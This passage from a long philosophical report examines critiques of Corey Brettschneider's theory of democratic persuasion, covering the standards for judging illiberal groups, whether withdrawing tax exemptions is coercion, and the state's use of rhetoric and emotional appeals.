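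Billingham argues that the society's rule described an ideal Christian lawyer, not a good citizen, and that the society did not want gay people to lose basic rights or the equal protection of the law. Brettschneider could answer that some private membership rules, such as a club's rule admitting only white people, still express contempt for people as citizens. The dispute is therefore about whether the society's rule is more like that club's or the vegetarian society's, and intelligent people disagree about that.

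### How plausible is plausible enough?

Billingham's first general objection is that Brettschneider uses different standards in different cases. At some points in the book, Brettschneider restricts persuasion to beliefs that "clearly conflict" with equal citizenship and protects any belief that a single plausible argument can reconcile with it. This standard explains why the state should leave headscarves and the priesthood alone.

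It would also seem to protect the Christian Legal Society. Billingham claims only that the arguments for the society are not obviously implausible. To make the society a target, Brettschneider needs a tougher standard, perhaps that the arguments against compatibility are better than the arguments for it. But if officials only have to find one side more convincing, they can target almost any position they reject, including opposition to affirmative action. Billingham cites other critics who question Brettschneider's verdicts, including Song in *The Liberal Tightrope* (2014).

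Brettschneider replied to critics in a symposium on his book in *Democratic Persuasion and Freedom of Speech* (2014). Billingham cites this reply and the book for the view that refusing to ordain women need not deny them equal status in society at large. This view is the most promising basis for a stable test. Officials would look at what a group thinks about people's standing as citizens, which explains why a rule about priests can be acceptable when a campaign to take away women's right to vote is not.

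But the test does not produce all of Brettschneider's verdicts. If a church can exclude women from the priesthood without denying their equality in society, a student society can presumably exclude people who reject its sexual ethics without denying theirs. Brettschneider could distinguish the cases by pointing to the Church's support for women in public life and asking whether the society showed similar support for gay citizens. That approach is workable, but it would make a group's wider record decisive. Two groups with identical membership rules could then be treated differently, and the Christian Legal Society might pass the test. To keep his verdict against the society, Brettschneider needs a further reason why its rule concerns citizenship and the Church's does not. Five years after the reply, Billingham still considered the standard unclear.

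An unclear standard causes practical problems. Billingham argues that citizens should be able to predict what will bring official censure, especially when it may lead to a group losing its tax exemption or a public employee losing a job. He also expects officials with wide discretion to intervene too often. Some vagueness is unavoidable, and courts apply standards such as "reasonable care" every day. But court precedents make those standards more predictable, and a mayor deciding whom to denounce has no comparable body of decisions to follow.

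### When officials have to judge theology

Many of the disputed practices have religious grounds, so officials may need to understand a group's theology, such as its beliefs about natural law, salvation or God's purposes in creating men and women, before they can judge what a practice means. Billingham objects that officials are not competent to do this. He also thinks religious groups have a legitimate interest in forming their own doctrines without their public standing depending on the state's interpretation. Even believers whom the state eventually clears may resent the inquiry.

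The objection is weak in the Hialeah case. The councilmen wanted the law to ban another religion's worship, and anyone can see that this conflicts with religious freedom without knowing whether the Bible permits animal sacrifice. The state can often criticise a political demand without addressing the theology behind it. As Billingham accepts, the state already decides whether people have violated others' rights, whatever their religious reasons.

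The priesthood is different because the Church makes no demand on the law. According to Billingham, Brettschneider's defence of the priesthood relies on particular claims about the Church's history, theology and attitude to women in public office. Officials who reasoned this way would need theology to clear a group as well as to condemn one. A well-known church with many scholars to explain its doctrines would have an advantage over a small sect whose beliefs officials found strange.

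Calabresi's discussion of Bob Jones University shows how easily this can happen. He argues that the university's ban on interracial dating could not have been based on religious principle, because no religion in the United States had widely held that such dating was forbidden. But a rare belief can still be religious. Calabresi could have condemned the ban as racist without deciding whether it was truly religious, and a government could do the same. So the theological objection doesn't rule out democratic persuasion, but it gives officials a strong reason to concentrate on what groups want for other citizens.

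### Thin and thick ideals of equality

Billingham traces many of these problems to an ambiguity in the ideal of free and equal citizenship. On a thin ideal, all citizens have equal public status and the law should protect their basic rights. These include bodily integrity, free expression and association, a fair trial, and the right to vote and stand for office. A thick ideal adds wider egalitarian commitments, such as same-sex marriage and an end to discriminatory membership rules.

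Billingham thinks that Brettschneider's general statements suggest a fairly thin ideal, but that his verdicts on particular cases often require a thick one. Lever quotes a passage that fits this reading, in which Brettschneider writes that the state should withhold non-profit status, and the subsidy it brings, from any group that rejects equality under the law. Lever considers this the bare minimum for democratic government and wants the state to be able to do more, while Billingham wants it to stay close to that minimum.

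The table below shows how the choice of ideal affects each case. Billingham applies the distinction to the Klan, same-sex marriage and the Christian Legal Society, and this report extends it to the others.

| View or practice | Brettschneider's verdict | Conflict with a thin ideal? | Conflict with a thick ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ku Klux Klan | Target | Yes | Yes |
| Opposition to affirmative action | Not a target | No | Possibly, if equality requires active correction of racial disadvantage |
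| Headscarf | Not a target | No | Disputed, because its meaning is disputed |
| All-male Catholic priesthood | Not a target | No | Yes, if groups must open their offices to everyone |
| Opposition to same-sex marriage | Apparently a target | No, on Billingham's account | Yes |
| Christian Legal Society's membership rule | Target | No | Yes |

Neither the thin ideal nor the thick one clearly supports all of Brettschneider's verdicts. Under a thin ideal, the state would have no grounds to criticize the Christian Legal Society's rule. An ideal thick enough to provide those grounds would make it hard to excuse the priesthood.

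Billingham also expects a thick ideal to keep expanding. Same-sex marriage was once highly controversial, and many liberals now regard it as essential to equal citizenship. Liberals could later argue that equal citizens cannot have very unequal wealth, or that associations must choose their leaders democratically. Each addition would make more groups targets of state persuasion, even though their beliefs had not changed. Someone who thinks wives should mainly care for children while husbands earn the family's income might already be a target.

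Billingham objects to the step from "this policy is part of equality" to "the state should put pressure on everyone who rejects it". He doesn't claim that the additions themselves would be mistaken. Ideas of equality have often improved by growing, and a government that had fixed its list of rights a century ago would have left out some that now seem basic. He would reserve democratic persuasion for groups that clearly and actively oppose the thin ideal, though he allows that this ideal may also grow slowly.

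This would remove most of the hard cases, but not all. Even a thin ideal includes equal protection of the law, and supporters of same-sex marriage can argue that a law denying marriage to gay couples violates equal protection. Similarly, a group might oppose interracial marriage while supporting everyone's right to vote, speak and receive a fair trial. Billingham could say that such a group really believes in racial inferiority and so rejects equal status, but he would then be relying on the kind of interpretation he wanted officials to avoid.

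A thin ideal is also poorly suited to preventing a Hateful Society, where the law leaves everyone's basic rights intact. If nearly every family and employer in a town believed women should stay at home, women there would have few opportunities even if nobody wanted to take away their vote. A government limited to the thin ideal could not criticise that belief.

Spinner-Halev proposes a test that depends more on circumstances. He would withdraw tax exemptions only for "invidious discrimination", meaning systematic discrimination within a group as part of a larger and unambiguous institutional effort to undermine the equality of citizens. Bob Jones University met this test because its policy dated from a period when white Southerners were founding private schools to preserve segregation. An all-girls chess club would not meet it. The test is useful because it considers both a practice and the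 wider effort behind it. But it also implies that a single isolated college might keep its exemption if it adopted the same racist rule today, which seems too generous if the state's purpose is to say what equality means.

Spinner-Halev designed his test for tax exemptions, where a mistake can cost a group a lot of money. Governments could use a broader standard when they only explain and defend their own laws. A minister can say why the law lets same-sex couples marry, and why this treats them as equals, without naming a church or calling its members hateful. Brettschneider already allows this gentler approach, and Billingham does not object to defending policies that go beyond the thin ideal. The two still disagree about the Christian Legal Society case, in which the law school went beyond explaining its values and withheld recognition from a group that did not share them.

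## When does persuasion turn into coercion?

Hastings College of the Law put the Christian Legal Society at a disadvantage for keeping its membership rule, but did not forbid the group to meet or make it change the rule. Whether a state that does this is still only persuading depends on the means-based limit. That limit, which Fox quotes from Brettschneider's book, rules out "any method that violates fundamental rights", and those rights include free speech and freedom of association.

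Brettschneider adapts a definition of coercion from the American philosopher Robert Nozick to distinguish the state's coercive acts from its expressive ones. On this definition, a threatened sanction against a person or group is coercive if it is meant to prohibit an action, an expression or a belief. The threat need not succeed, so the law still coerces a burglar who breaks in despite the risk of prison. Coercion can be justified, as it is in laws against murder. Some philosophers prefer a "moralised" definition, on which a threat counts as coercion only if it is unjustified. Brettschneider rejects this and asks whether the state is trying to deny someone a choice.

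### A speech and a school lesson

A mayor who condemns the Klan in a speech threatens nobody, and Klan members can ignore the speech. By the definition, this is not coercion. Billingham thinks it goes too far to call all the state's deliberate attempts to influence opinion coercive because the state is so much more powerful than any citizen. He leaves open whether official condemnation of a particular group could amount to a "symbolic sanction".

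Brettschneider also denies that the Senate coerced Samuel Alito by asking about his Princeton club, even though senators could have voted against him. Rejection would have kept Alito off the U.S. Supreme Court, but he would still have had the right to belong to the club. Brettschneider reasons in the same way about grants, tax exemptions and, at first, jobs. He concludes that the state has not prohibited a belief if people can keep it and accept the loss.

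School is a harder case because the law compels children to attend. Brettschneider replies that the state can compel pupils to attend a lesson without compelling them to agree with it. Teachers may defend equality, but they should reason with pupils who disagree and let them debate hard cases. They should not silence dissenters or make pupils recite the values being taught. The same reasoning would forbid a teacher to give lower marks for disagreeing. Still, a pupil cannot leave the lesson as an adult can walk away from the mayor's speech.

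Lever doubts that either "coercion" or "persuasion" describes schooling well. One government may compel attendance because it wants educated citizens, which is plainly coercive. Another may compel it to protect parents and children who want an education but face pressure from relatives, their religion or powerful people who find it inconvenient. The second law might not force anyone to do anything they don't want to do. Identical attendance laws can therefore have different aims, which is a problem for a definition that depends on the state's aim.

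### Grants and the only library

Suppose some students at a state university form a group to oppose the admission of women and racial minorities. Brettschneider thinks they have a right to speak on campus, write in the student newspaper and argue for their views in class. The university cannot ban the group, but can refuse to fund it. The students lose only money that the university might have given them, and they can raise money elsewhere, so Brettschneider does not regard the refusal as coercion.

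He makes an exception where people have no alternative to what the state provides. If the state owned every media outlet, it would arguably violate a group's freedom of speech by denying it access. A state library would do the same if it had the only copies of certain books and kept hate groups from reading them. He told Public Ethics Radio that people in the 1970s thought a group without access to television had effectively lost its right to speak, and that this reasoning led to the Klan having programmes on public access channels. He thinks the argument is weaker now that groups can use the internet.

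The exception is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the definition. The university may have the same aim whether or not the students can find other funding, but they have less choice if they can't. The state's aim therefore cannot be the only thing that matters.

### Bob Jones University's tax exemption

Bob Jones University admitted black students but banned interracial dating. Brettschneider told Public Ethics Radio that the university also threatened to expel students who joined the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, or who argued for a right to interracial marriage. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, denied the university tax-exempt status, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1983. Donors to an exempt organisation can deduct their gifts from taxable income, so the public indirectly pays part of each gift. Brettschneider supports the decision and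 would also revoke the exemption of the Westboro Baptist Church, which protests at military funerals because it thinks God is condemning America for protecting gay rights.

The university could keep its rule if it gave up the exemption, and it did so for a long time. In the same interview, Brettschneider used this to show that the state can take away a subsidy and leave the right intact. But by his own definition, a threat can be coercive even when it fails, so the university's ability to survive the pressure doesn't show that the pressure wasn't coercive.

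### The teacher in the Klan

Brettschneider thinks a public school may dismiss a teacher who promotes the Klan's views, even if only in a newspaper or a speech outside school. He argues that such a teacher would undermine the school's message of equality, and that the state should not support hateful viewpoints by employing people who endorse them. He would protect a teacher who merely criticised the school's budget.

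A Klan member dismissed from teaching loses a livelihood but can stay in the Klan and look for other work. In 2010 Brettschneider argued that this was not coercion because the state was not trying to deprive "all individuals" of the choice to adopt a hateful view. That argument conflicts with his own definition of coercion, which covers threats against a single person. Billingham reports that in the 2012 book Brettschneider admits the dismissal seems coercive but considers it permissible because it violates no rights. The later answer is more candid, but it accepts that democratic persuasion may sometimes include coercion.

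### The parking fine

Billingham tests the definition on a driver fined for parking in a restricted area, which he considers a standard case of coercion. The driver can park there and pay the fine, just as Bob Jones University can keep its rule and lose its exemption. If having that choice means the university is not coerced, then the driver is not coerced either. The same could be said of any threat, since people can always do the forbidden thing and suffer the consequences. A definition that lets the state redescribe every threat as a free choice cannot be right.

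Billingham traces the mistake to the phrase about "prohibiting". Nozick instead wrote that "P aims to keep Q from choosing to perform action A". A city that fines drivers for parking in a restricted area aims to keep them from choosing to park there, and a tax authority that threatens a college's exemption unless the college drops a rule aims to keep it from choosing to keep the rule. Billingham argues that both threats are therefore coercive on Nozick's wording. Nozick also thought that coercion had to succeed, a condition Brettschneider drops. If we restore it, the state did not coerce Bob Jones University, because the university held out, but it also does not coerce a driver who parks and pays the fine, so the two cases are still alike.

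Brettschneider had used the parking example in 2010 to make the opposite point. He wrote that a fine for parking in a red zone is meant to force people not to park there, not to give them the choice of paying to do so. A financial inducement is meant to convince people to choose one way but leaves them the right to refuse.

This distinction has some merit. A parking meter charges people for doing something legal, whereas a fine punishes them for doing something illegal, and a city might tow the car of someone who treated the fine as a daily fee. Bob Jones University broke no law by giving up its exemption and keeping its rule. But a government could use the same distinction to justify charging people an extra thousand dollars a year for holding racist opinions, provided the opinions remained legal. According to Billingham, Brettschneider accepts that taxing individuals differently because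 of their viewpoints would be coercive, so Brettschneider needs a reason to treat organisations differently.

Billingham finds two possible reasons in Brettschneider's book for treating a tax on individuals' opinions as coercive but not the threat to remove a group's tax exemption, and he rejects both. The first is that people commonly regard the tax on individuals as coercive. But as Song pointed out, a group threatened with losing its exemption will probably see that as coercive too. The second is that individuals have a right not to be taxed according to their opinions, while groups do not. If this means that the state may coerce whenever it violates no rights, the ban on coercion no longer holds. If it means that a threat is coercive only when it violates a right, Brettschneider has adopted the kind of moralised definition that he rejects.

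### Taking something away or no longer giving it

Brettschneider might still argue that the state doesn't punish people when it merely stops giving them something. Billingham's argument is about threats to withdraw an exemption that a group already has, because the group would then be worse off if it continued as before. Refusing a new grant leaves a group no worse off than it was, so the student group's case is easier for Brettschneider than the university's.

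The law professor Larry Alexander (2017), in *Brettschneider and 'democratic persuasion'*, objects that the difference between a penalty and a lost subsidy depends on a baseline, meaning the treatment a group would receive without the subsidy. If the baseline is the worst treatment the government could lawfully give everyone, losing a tax exemption is just the end of a subsidy, because the government could abolish all such exemptions. But by the same reasoning, a government that could lawfully tax every group at 95% could tax only illiberal groups at that rate, tax the others at nothing, and claim to be subsidising the others.

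Alexander asks whether Bob Jones University receives a subsidy if it needs more police and fire protection than its taxes pay for, and whether the state could then withdraw the extra protection. Brettschneider tries to prevent this by giving hate groups a right to the resources they need to express their views. Under that right, hate groups may hold rallies that cost the public money if other groups may. Alexander finds this inconsistent, because a government that could refuse everyone permission for such rallies is subsidising the groups it allows to hold them.

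Brettschneider can reasonably answer that some benefits matter more than others to a person's ability to speak. A Klan march might be impossible without police protection, while a college can still teach without a tax exemption. But officials would then have to judge how badly a group needs each benefit, and could not decide the question just by calling the benefit a "subsidy."

A recent case shows the weakness of Brettschneider's definition more clearly. In spring 2025 President Donald Trump threatened Harvard University's tax-exempt status, accusing the university of promoting political and "terrorist inspired" sickness. *Symmetry and Speech* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, reports that his administration later threatened nonprofits that advocate critical race theory, Palestinian rights and action on climate change, and argues that the threats are unconstitutional.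 Harvard could have kept its opinions and paid the tax, so the threat was not coercive on Brettschneider's definition. He could still condemn it under the substance-based limit, because a university can displease a president without rejecting equal citizenship, but the means-based limit gives Harvard no protection. Anyone who thinks Trump was trying to coerce Harvard has reason to think the tax authority coerced Bob Jones University, even though Bob Jones's rule was much worse than Harvard's conduct.

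### Drop the limit or drop the tools

Billingham concludes that defenders of democratic persuasion face a dilemma. They can keep the ban on coercion, but then the state must stop threatening groups with the loss of their exemptions. This would weaken Brettschneider's reply to critics who say that speeches alone will not change anyone's mind, because he often answers them by pointing to the state's spending. Or they can let the state use some coercion, but then they must explain why it may not simply ban the views, since Brettschneider is committed to opposing such bans.

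Brettschneider could take a middle position based on the wording of the means-based limit, which forbids methods that violate fundamental rights. He could stop claiming that losing a tax exemption is never coercive and argue only that nobody has a right to one. He could still oppose bans, because people do have a right to speak. This is probably his best position, but it changes the argument. Bob Jones University could admit that no one is entitled to a tax exemption and still claim a right not to lose one because of its opinions. Similarly, students have no right to a university prize, but they could fairly complain if the university gave prizes only to supporters of the government. Brettschneider would have to show why hateful viewpoints are an exception.

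The same question arises about jobs, where people could lose more. Billingham argues that Brettschneider's reasons for dismissing a Klansman also apply to people with much milder views. A teacher who believes husbands should earn the family's income might treat boys and girls equally and never mention the belief at school. If the belief conflicts with equal citizenship, he could still lose his job for expressing it elsewhere. Brettschneider's reasons may even cover a belief the teacher never expresses, since the state would still be paying someone who holds it.

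In 2015, the public sector employed 15.3% of employees in the United States, 16.4% in the United Kingdom and an average of 18.1% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to OECD figures that Billingham cites. The state could close these jobs to people with such views, but the figures do not measure how many people would lose their jobs. Billingham accepts that Brettschneider does not want officials to examine every employee's opinions. Even so, a nurse or a tax clerk who opposed same-sex marriage would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

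Brettschneider could limit dismissals to jobs in which a person's opinions are likely to affect the work. This fits his first reason, since a Klansman may be unable to teach equality convincingly. Billingham doubts that the second reason allows this limit, because the state pays road engineers just as it pays teachers. He also thinks that even the narrower rule would keep many religious conservatives out of teaching, medicine and the civil service. He expects this pressure to alienate people, who would then retreat into their own schools and charities and meet fewer people who disagree with them. He cites no evidence that this has happened.

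### Taxing people to argue with them

Alexander argues that even speeches and lessons involve coercion, because the government funds them with taxes that people are forced to pay. Citizens who reject equality must therefore fund the case against their own views, and they have less money left to publish their replies. Parents who withdraw their children from public schools because they object to the lessons must pay for other schooling as well as the taxes that fund public schools. Alexander accepts that this coercion is less direct than punishing people for what they say.

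The obvious reply is that all public spending works this way. Pacifists pay for the army, and smokers for warnings about smoking. If a state could never fund a message that some taxpayers disliked, it could hardly run a school. Brettschneider argued on Public Ethics Radio that the state cannot avoid expressing values because it spends money all the time, so the question is which values it should express.

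Alexander also confuses forcing people to pay for a message with forcing them to change their minds. A tax that funds the mayor's speech is coercive on anyone's definition, but it does not threaten a Klansman for disagreeing with the speech, because he pays the same as a neighbour with the same income who agrees with it. Bob Jones University's case is different because the amount of tax it owed depended on the rule it kept.

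The remaining objection is about fairness. Alexander suspects that Brettschneider would protest if the government used his taxes to campaign for classical liberalism, which favours a small state and free markets, and refused to fund groups that wanted more redistribution. Brettschneider no doubt would, but he could reply that both sides of that dispute accept equal citizenship, so the state should not campaign for either. Alexander does not claim that official speech or the withdrawal of subsidies necessarily violates anyone's rights. He concludes that they do not remove the paradox of a liberal state acting illiberally toward illiberal groups.

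### Is persuasion too weak?

Other critics think Brettschneider restrains the state too much. The philosopher Sarah Conly praised his *When the State Speaks* as "both provocative and persuasive", but in 2016 she published *In Defense of the (Somewhat More) Invasive State*. Billingham cites this article among works whose authors think the Catholic Church should lose its tax exemption or even be prosecuted for discriminatory hiring. The political theorist Susan Okin had earlier criticised William Galston for supporting the decision against Bob Jones University while opposing the same treatment for schools that discriminate against women teachers.

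This complaint has force. When a school refuses to hire a woman, an official's speech about equality does not get her the job. If her exclusion is a serious wrong, the state seems to owe her more than sympathy.

Brettschneider would still let the state punish discrimination by hotels, restaurants and ordinary employers, because his means-based limit applies only when the state tries to change people's views. His disagreement with these critics is mainly about churches and private associations. If a church is exercising freedom of religion and association when it chooses its priests, the state would violate the limit by prosecuting it to change its doctrine. If the church is simply an employer, the state would only be enforcing the law that binds every other employer. The two sides disagree about how far the church's rights extend, and defining coercion would not settle that.

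In an interview for Public Ethics Radio, Christian Barry asked Brettschneider why, if hate speech does serious harm, the state should not use every tool against it. Brettschneider doubted that coercion always works better than persuasion. He added that fewer people go to prison when the state relies on persuasion, which matters especially in the United States, which already imprisons so many.

Lever thinks the choice between coercion and persuasion leaves out other things a state can do. The Catholic Church can provide hospitals and adoption services partly because it enjoyed unfair advantages in the past, so a state could move subsidies from the Church to more democratic groups without trying to change anyone's beliefs. She asks whether the state could also fund reform movements within the Church, or pay breakaway Catholic adoption agencies to serve gay couples. New choices like these can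 change what people want and believe even if no official argues with them. But funding one side of a dispute among Catholics is also dangerous, because the government would be helping to decide what their Church teaches.

Lever also finds Brettschneider's conditions on funding too strict in one respect. Brettschneider argues that Catholic adoption agencies have no right to public money if they refuse to place children with gay couples. Lever asks whether the state might still fund such an agency where gay couples already have enough agencies to choose from but heterosexual couples do not. A government that considered only the agency's views might leave children without homes to avoid supporting a belief it rejects.

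Robin West (2014), in *Liberty, Equality, and State Responsibilities*, is largely sympathetic to Brettschneider but fears what she calls the "Hypocritical State", which praises equality while treating people unequally. Her main example is American criminal justice. Judges, prosecutors and teachers speak of the presumption of innocence and the dignity of defendants, while the country imprisons a larger share of its citizens than some dictatorships do. Brettschneider's theory does not excuse this, since this treatment violates the equality that officials are supposed to defend. But West worries that the state's rhetoric can distract citizens from what it is doing, and a government's speeches can have this effect without breaking any rule against coercive persuasion.

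## May the state use emotion and rhetoric, or only reasons?

A government can manipulate people without threatening them, so officials need more than a rule against coercion to know how they may speak. They can argue for equality, but they can also influence listeners with a frightening story, a choir or a constantly repeated slogan. Fox calls these methods extra-rational persuasion because they go beyond giving reasons.

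Brettschneider allows the state a good deal of emotion and rhetoric. In passages Fox quotes from his book, he writes that a state that gives explicit reasons need not "avoid emotion or rhetorical persuasiveness". He thinks officials who can defend equality in either a dull or a convincing way should choose the convincing one, other things being equal. This fits the theory's purpose, since *Averting Two Dystopias* requires the state to argue for its values, not merely recite them.

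He requires that the rhetoric be truthful and that officials combine it with reasons. He rules out subliminal messages, as well as propaganda that avoids reasons and relies on mockery, character assassination or the denial of someone's humanity. The state owes respect even to citizens who reject equality. A mayor may therefore tell the story of a lynching to explain why the Klan is wrong, but may not call its members vermin.

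Fox finds this rule too loose. Brettschneider excludes subliminal methods because they "shun reason altogether", but almost any message can pass that test by including a reason somewhere. A film that made its audience cry for half an hour and then gave one sentence about equal rights might satisfy both conditions. Fox also complains that Brettschneider has no theory of rhetoric of his own and sends readers to the political theorists Simone Chambers and Bryan Garsten.

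### Rhetoric that seeks to win

Many philosophers have distrusted rhetoric because it appeals to feeling. Immanuel Kant complained that it wins people over before they can judge and so robs them of their freedom. Chambers, in *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere*, argues that the greatest danger is instead that an orator does not have to answer anyone, which she takes to be Plato's main objection. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus delivers a long speech and tries to leave, and the others make him stay and defend it.

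Chambers calls speech "plebiscitary rhetoric" when it aims first at winning support and only secondarily at the merits of the case. Such speech can be calm. Her examples include "crafted talk", in which politicians settle on a policy and then use polls to find the words and symbols that will sell it. Opponents of a health care reform, for instance, might learn that the phrase "big government" makes people uneasy and repeat it. The phrase triggers a bias that people already have without informing them about the reform.

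Chambers contrasts this with "deliberative rhetoric", which makes people think and see things in new ways. Her example is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. King's listeners could not question him, and he appealed strongly to their emotions, but he also asked them to think through their values. Chambers cites the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who noted that people often disguise self-interested claims as neutral by sounding dispassionate, and that demands for a neutral manner tend to exclude less powerful groups. A rule against emotion would have excluded King's speech but allowed a dispassionate, poll-tested press release.

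Persuasion is plebiscitary when the speaker does not care how people come to agree. Democratic persuasion is not plebiscitary merely because the state has settled on its conclusion before it speaks, since King had also made up his mind about segregation. But an official who would be just as happy to win support with a catchy slogan does not care how people come to agree, and Brettschneider's advice to choose the more convincing method does little to discourage this attitude. Fox adds that Chambers is mainly interested in how a mass public deliberates and makes decisions, whereas Brettschneider is at least as interested in how individual citizens develop their moral powers. Chambers's theory therefore cannot simply fill the gap in Brettschneider's.

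### Why officials might need rhetoric

Other readers think Brettschneider is too wary of rhetoric. In *Democratic Rhetoric* (2014), Josiah Ober, a political scientist and classicist at Stanford, compares studying democratic speech without rhetoric to studying a car without its engine. He agrees with most of Brettschneider's theory but doubts that his examples would persuade many people. Most are U.S. Supreme Court opinions, which hardly anyone reads except constitutional lawyers and political theorists. The others include Clinton's apology for Tuskegee and a rebuke by Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, to people who attacked Muslims over a planned Islamic centre. Ober thinks none of these belongs among the ten greatest speeches in defence of democracy and rights.

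Ober offers ten examples of his own, from the poems in which Solon defended his reforms in Athens in 594 BC to Barack Obama's 2013 remark that "Trayvon Martin could have been me", about a black teenager shot dead in Florida. Another is Lyndon Johnson's 1965 address to Congress on voting rights, in which he borrowed the civil rights movement's words "we shall overcome". Ober argues that all ten speeches rest on reasons but go well beyond them, using storytelling, style and delivery to appeal to civic virtues and to emotions other than hatred. He asks Brettschneider which of them count as proper democratic persuasion.

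Johnson's address seems to satisfy Brettschneider's rule easily, since he gave reasons for protecting the vote and attacked nobody's humanity. But this is partly because the rule is so permissive. Ober wants a new theory of responsible public rhetoric that would explain when appeals to emotion and virtue are compatible with giving citizens reasons for their rights, and how great speeches change people's attitudes and move them to act in defence of equal citizenship.

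To test the theory, Ober suggests five policies without insisting that Brettschneider should accept them:

- The president and state governors would give a yearly "State of the Citizenship" address on the reasons for rights.
- Supreme Court justices would explain their votes on equal citizenship briefly and in plain language.
- Elected officials would swear that they believe in equal rights and state their own reasons. Those who blatantly broke the oath could face public exposure, fines or loss of office.
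- New citizens would take a similar oath.
- The government would make sure people noticed the most important of these statements, for example by requiring every television station to carry them or by emailing every citizen.

The first two would fit Brettschneider's theory well and would address the complaint that nobody reads court opinions. The oaths are harder to accept. Brettschneider would not let schools make pupils pledge allegiance to the values taught in a lesson, and it is hard to see why an adult immigrant deserves less respect. Fining a legislator for a vote would also be coercive by his definition.

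### Holding values for reasons

Fox's critique makes three arguments, from autonomy, authority and stability. The argument from autonomy starts from the idea that people want their lives to make sense to them, and that this requires acting for good reasons. People can step back from their desires and ask what they should do, and they can decide, at least in part, what kind of person to be. Fox gives the example of someone in a pub who makes room for a customer carrying more than two pints. This person thinks of themselves as someone who makes room, and doesn't consult a rule about drinks.

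Moral principles matter most when they become part of a person's identity. Democratic persuasion tries to change that identity, so that someone who identifies as a white supremacist comes to identify as an equal partner with other citizens. Fox argues that people hold a value autonomously only if they endorse it for the reasons in its favour. If stirring music and repetition produce the change, citizens may end up with the right value but will have lost a chance to work it out for themselves. He accepts that this loss might sometimes be worth it.

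One difficulty is that emotions are not always separate from reasons. Fox mentions the philosopher Jamie Dow's interpretation of Aristotle, on which a frightened person takes the situation to warrant fear. If this is right, a speaker who makes an audience angry about a lynching may be helping them see that it was an outrage, which is a reason to oppose the people who defend it. Fox does not examine this view. It would answer his objection to many emotional appeals, though it offers less support for a slogan that works only by repetition.

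Another difficulty is that few people reason their way into bigotry. The Klansmen in Carroll County burned their cross to the sound of "Amazing Grace", and many racists first absorb their views from family and friends. An official who answers only with arguments may not change these associations. Fox could reply that the Klan's use of such methods does not entitle the state to use them, but the citizens he wants to protect were often not reasoning freely before the state spoke.

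### Authority over actions and over values

The second part of Fox's critique draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. According to Raz, one person normally has authority over another if the second would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by deciding alone. For example, each person has reasons to help prevent climate change, but people will do so much more effectively if they all follow rules set by a common authority.

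Once an authority issues a directive, people should act on it rather than on their own view of the original reasons. They may still think about those reasons and even conclude that the directive is mistaken. As Raz puts it, what matters to the person in authority is "not what the subject thinks, but how he acts".

Fox argues that this justification does not cover shaping what citizens care about. People need a common authority to cut emissions, but not to form a moral identity. A state that uses emotional techniques to instil values claims a power beyond its authority to make laws, and Brettschneider does not explain where that power comes from.

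A defender could reply that the state is only giving advice, like an expert whom people may ignore. Fox answers that a state that persuades through monuments and holidays is doing much more than advising. A good financial adviser explains the options, and does not play the national anthem or put up statues if the client ignores the advice.

The example shows that the state is not merely an adviser, but it doesn't show that the state needs Raz's kind of authority to speak. Authority in this sense explains why people should obey, and nobody has to obey a monument. Charities appeal to people's emotions without authority over them. But the state does need some justification for using public money and its official standing in this way. Brettschneider would appeal to its duty to publicise the reasons for rights, but that duty may require only explanation, so Fox can still ask what entitles the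 state to go further.

### Persuasion that wears off

Fox's third argument is against Brettschneider's claim that democratic persuasion makes rights more secure. People often leave a talk convinced, but when someone challenges them they can't remember the arguments and may return to their old opinion. Beliefs produced by advertising are even more fragile. A commercial can leave viewers with a vague idea that a soft drink will make them popular, but Fox hopes the idea will vanish as soon as anyone questions it.

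He thinks values adopted for reasons last longer because people lose something by abandoning them. Someone who has thought about equality and made it part of their identity cannot join in racist abuse without betraying that identity. A person who only picked up a warm feeling about equality from a campaign has nothing to help them resist a persuasive racist.

This account of why reasons help is plausible, but it is also a psychological prediction, which Fox supports with everyday experience rather than experiments. Many people are obvious counterexamples because they keep a religion or national loyalty they absorbed as children, however often others challenge it. Fox accepts that much of people's identity forms this way, but he expects them to reject any part that comes to seem unsupported by reasons, which the endurance of prejudice suggests they often fail to do.

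Even so, Fox's positive suggestions do not depend on the prediction. He wants the state to help people see how principles they already hold support equal citizenship. He also wants schools to treat pupils increasingly as rational agents as they grow older, and voluntary civic education to be available to all adults.

### Fox's third limit

Fox would allow the state to use emotional appeals, but he proposes adding an "autonomy-based limit" to Brettschneider's means-based and substance-based ones. Under this limit, the state may use extra-rational persuasion only to make citizens aware of considerations that bear on their political decisions and that they might otherwise miss. It may not use such methods to drive people towards a conclusion.

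Fox imagines a state-sponsored museum exhibition showing a documentary about Ireland's Magdalene laundries. These institutions effectively imprisoned tens of thousands of women and used them as free labour, and many of the women had to give up their newborn babies. In 2013 the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny, apologised for the state's part in this. In Fox's view, the director may use music to draw attention to an important piece of testimony or to the particular horror of an event, but not simply to make viewers feel what the director wants them to feel. Fox defends emotional charity advertisements in the same way. People hear about so much suffering that they become numb to it, and an emotional image can make them consider it again.

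Fox admits that the limit rests on a fine distinction, because it depends on the persuader's intention. Two directors could make identical films while only one of them acts wrongly. The limit is therefore useful to a conscientious official but much less useful to a citizen who suspects the government of manipulation. Officials may also have both intentions at once, since a state that engages in democratic persuasion always hopes that people will come to believe in equality.

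The limit is easier to apply if critics judge an appeal by what it does. They can ask which fact or argument a piece of music or an image brings to people's attention, and whether it is true and relevant. If nobody can name one, the appeal fails the test. This version would not catch every bad intention, but outsiders could use it to check the state's work. The state could still hope to change people's minds, provided that it relied on reasons to convince them.

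### Reasons that crowd people out

Giving someone reasons can also be disrespectful. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai considers people who offer others good reasons because they don't trust them to recognise or weigh those reasons themselves. For example, a worried friend may give someone facing an important decision so much sound advice that the person has no time to think. As Fox summarises the view, persuasion is paternalistic when it comes from this mixture of distrust and concern, conveys that the other person can't weigh reasons adequately, and denies them the chance to engage with the reasons on their own.

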